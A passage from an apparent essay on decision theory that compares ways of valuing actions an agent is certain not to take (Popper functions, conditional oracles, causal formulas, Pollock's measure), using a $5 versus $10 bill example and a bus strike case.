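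This moves the difficulty to the equation for what the agent receives. That equation has to specify what would follow from an act that never occurs, and the agent cannot confirm it from its own behaviour. Structural models satisfy a condition called consistency: if someone does A, then what would happen if they did A is what does happen. For an agent that always takes the $5, this ties the causal value of the $5 to something the agent can observe, but not the causal value of the $10. Information about the $10 has to come from elsewhere, such as the laws of physics, other people who have spent $10 bills, or the agent's experience with similar objects. Sjölander therefore distinguishes the true equations from the agent's own model of them, and a causal decision theorist acts on the model.

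In a standard model of learning, an agent can keep a mistaken belief about an action it never takes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on interacting learning agents, describes agents whose hypotheses each give the probability of the next observation for every action, including those the agent never takes. After each observation, the agent increases its credence in the hypotheses that predicted it better than average. Suppose an agent choosing between $5 and a $10 bill gives credence 0.6 to the hypothesis that the $10 bill would turn to dust and 0.4 to the hypothesis that it is an ordinary bill. It values taking the $10 at $4, so it takes the $5. Both hypotheses predicted that it would receive $5, so its credences don't change. If it considers only the immediate payoff, it can repeat this choice a million times without correcting its mistake.

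The agent at least has a reason to correct this mistake. Trying the $10 once would cost it an expected $1, but would give it a 40% chance of gaining an extra $5 on every later occasion. The experiment is therefore worthwhile if the agent expects even one more choice of the same kind, but not if it faces the choice only once. The paper mainly concerns *embedded* agents, which predict their own actions along with everything else. The division by zero returns for these agents because the paper uses the ratio formula for conditional probability.

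When the agent's program fully determines its choice, it is also unclear what the world would be like if the agent chose differently. The post about conditional oracles objects that a causal agent that always takes the $10 has to evaluate the $5 by imagining a violation of physical law, which could have other important consequences. Deleting one equation avoids the question by stipulating that nothing else changes. This is usually a reasonable way to assess an action, since someone who asks what would happen if they took the $5 isn't asking how a violation of physical law in their circuits would affect nearby equipment. But someone still has to decide which facts to hold fixed, because the formula doesn't specify them.

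Chance raises a similar issue for causal theories that use credences in conditionals, as Mullen's does. In the comments on the post about the coin, Pruss worries that having a credence in "if I loaded the coin, it would land heads" requires a fact about how a coin would have landed in a toss that never happens. Another commenter, Philippe Bélanger, answers that we could reasonably give such statements probabilities without assuming such a fact. Sjölander's equations do require one, because in them each person's background conditions determine the result of every act that person might perform. A causal theorist who shares Pruss's worry can let the hypotheses describe chances instead. If you are certain that loading the coin would give heads a chance of 1/4, loading it is worth $2, and you need no view about how any particular toss would have gone.

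### Comparing the values

The table gives each method's value for taking the $10 when the agent is certain to take the $5 and 80% confident that the other bill is real.

| Method | Value of taking the $10 | What fixes it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popper function | Anything from $0 to $10 | What the agent would believe if it found it had taken the bill | Taking the bill may be a sign of something that choosing it wouldn't cause |
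| Limit or infinitesimal | Anything from $0 to $10 | How slips depend on the state of the bill | Slips may differ from deliberate choices |
| Bounds | Between $0 and $10 | The best and worst possible results | Permits either choice |
| Conditional oracle | $8 | Slips in the oracle's answers | Something else may react to the slips |
| Causal formula | $8 | The agent's beliefs about what the bill would yield | Those beliefs may be false and never tested |

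The causal formula is the simplest way to get $8, and people can debate its crucial assumption. We can ask a scientist or a bank clerk whether $10 bills turn to dust, but we have no obvious expert to ask about the relative rates of slips that never happen. An evidential theorist can get the same result by adopting a Popper function on which taking the bill is no evidence about whether it is real. This function seems right for the bills, but the evidential theorist needs a reason beyond the axioms to choose it.

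### Actions the agent cannot try

None of these remedies was designed for an agent that is unable to act. Once the person in the bus strike example learns that no buses are running, going to the film has probability 0. A Popper function can restore its expected value, but that value is naturally 10, because someone who did get to the film would enjoy it. The causal formula also gives 10 if one writes "goes to the film" into the equations and changes nothing else. Both methods therefore rank the film above the book, which is worth 7. This is arguably worse than giving the film no value, since the person could at least see from a missing value that something is wrong.

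The same methods do better when applied to a choice instead of an ordinary action. The conditional oracle is designed to evaluate choices, since it compares the possible outputs of the agent's program, and the rest of the world determines what follows from each. If the program chooses the film and there is no bus, the wasted evening is one of the results. Schwarz's tags work in the same way, and a Popper function or the causal formula can give a value to a tag that the agent is certain it won't choose. Evaluating choices accounts for the missing bus, and the new probabilities account for the agent's certainty about its own choice.

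Someone who prefers to keep ordinary actions can combine the remedies with Pollock's measure. A Popper function can supply the values that the measure lacks when the person is certain they cannot try to go to the film, so the film's score of 0 no longer has to be stipulated. It can also supply a value for nil when the agent is certain that it will do something. In the case of the two bills, Pollock's discount makes no difference because the agent is certain that it can take either. Whether it takes the right bill still depends on the probabilities it uses to value each attempt.
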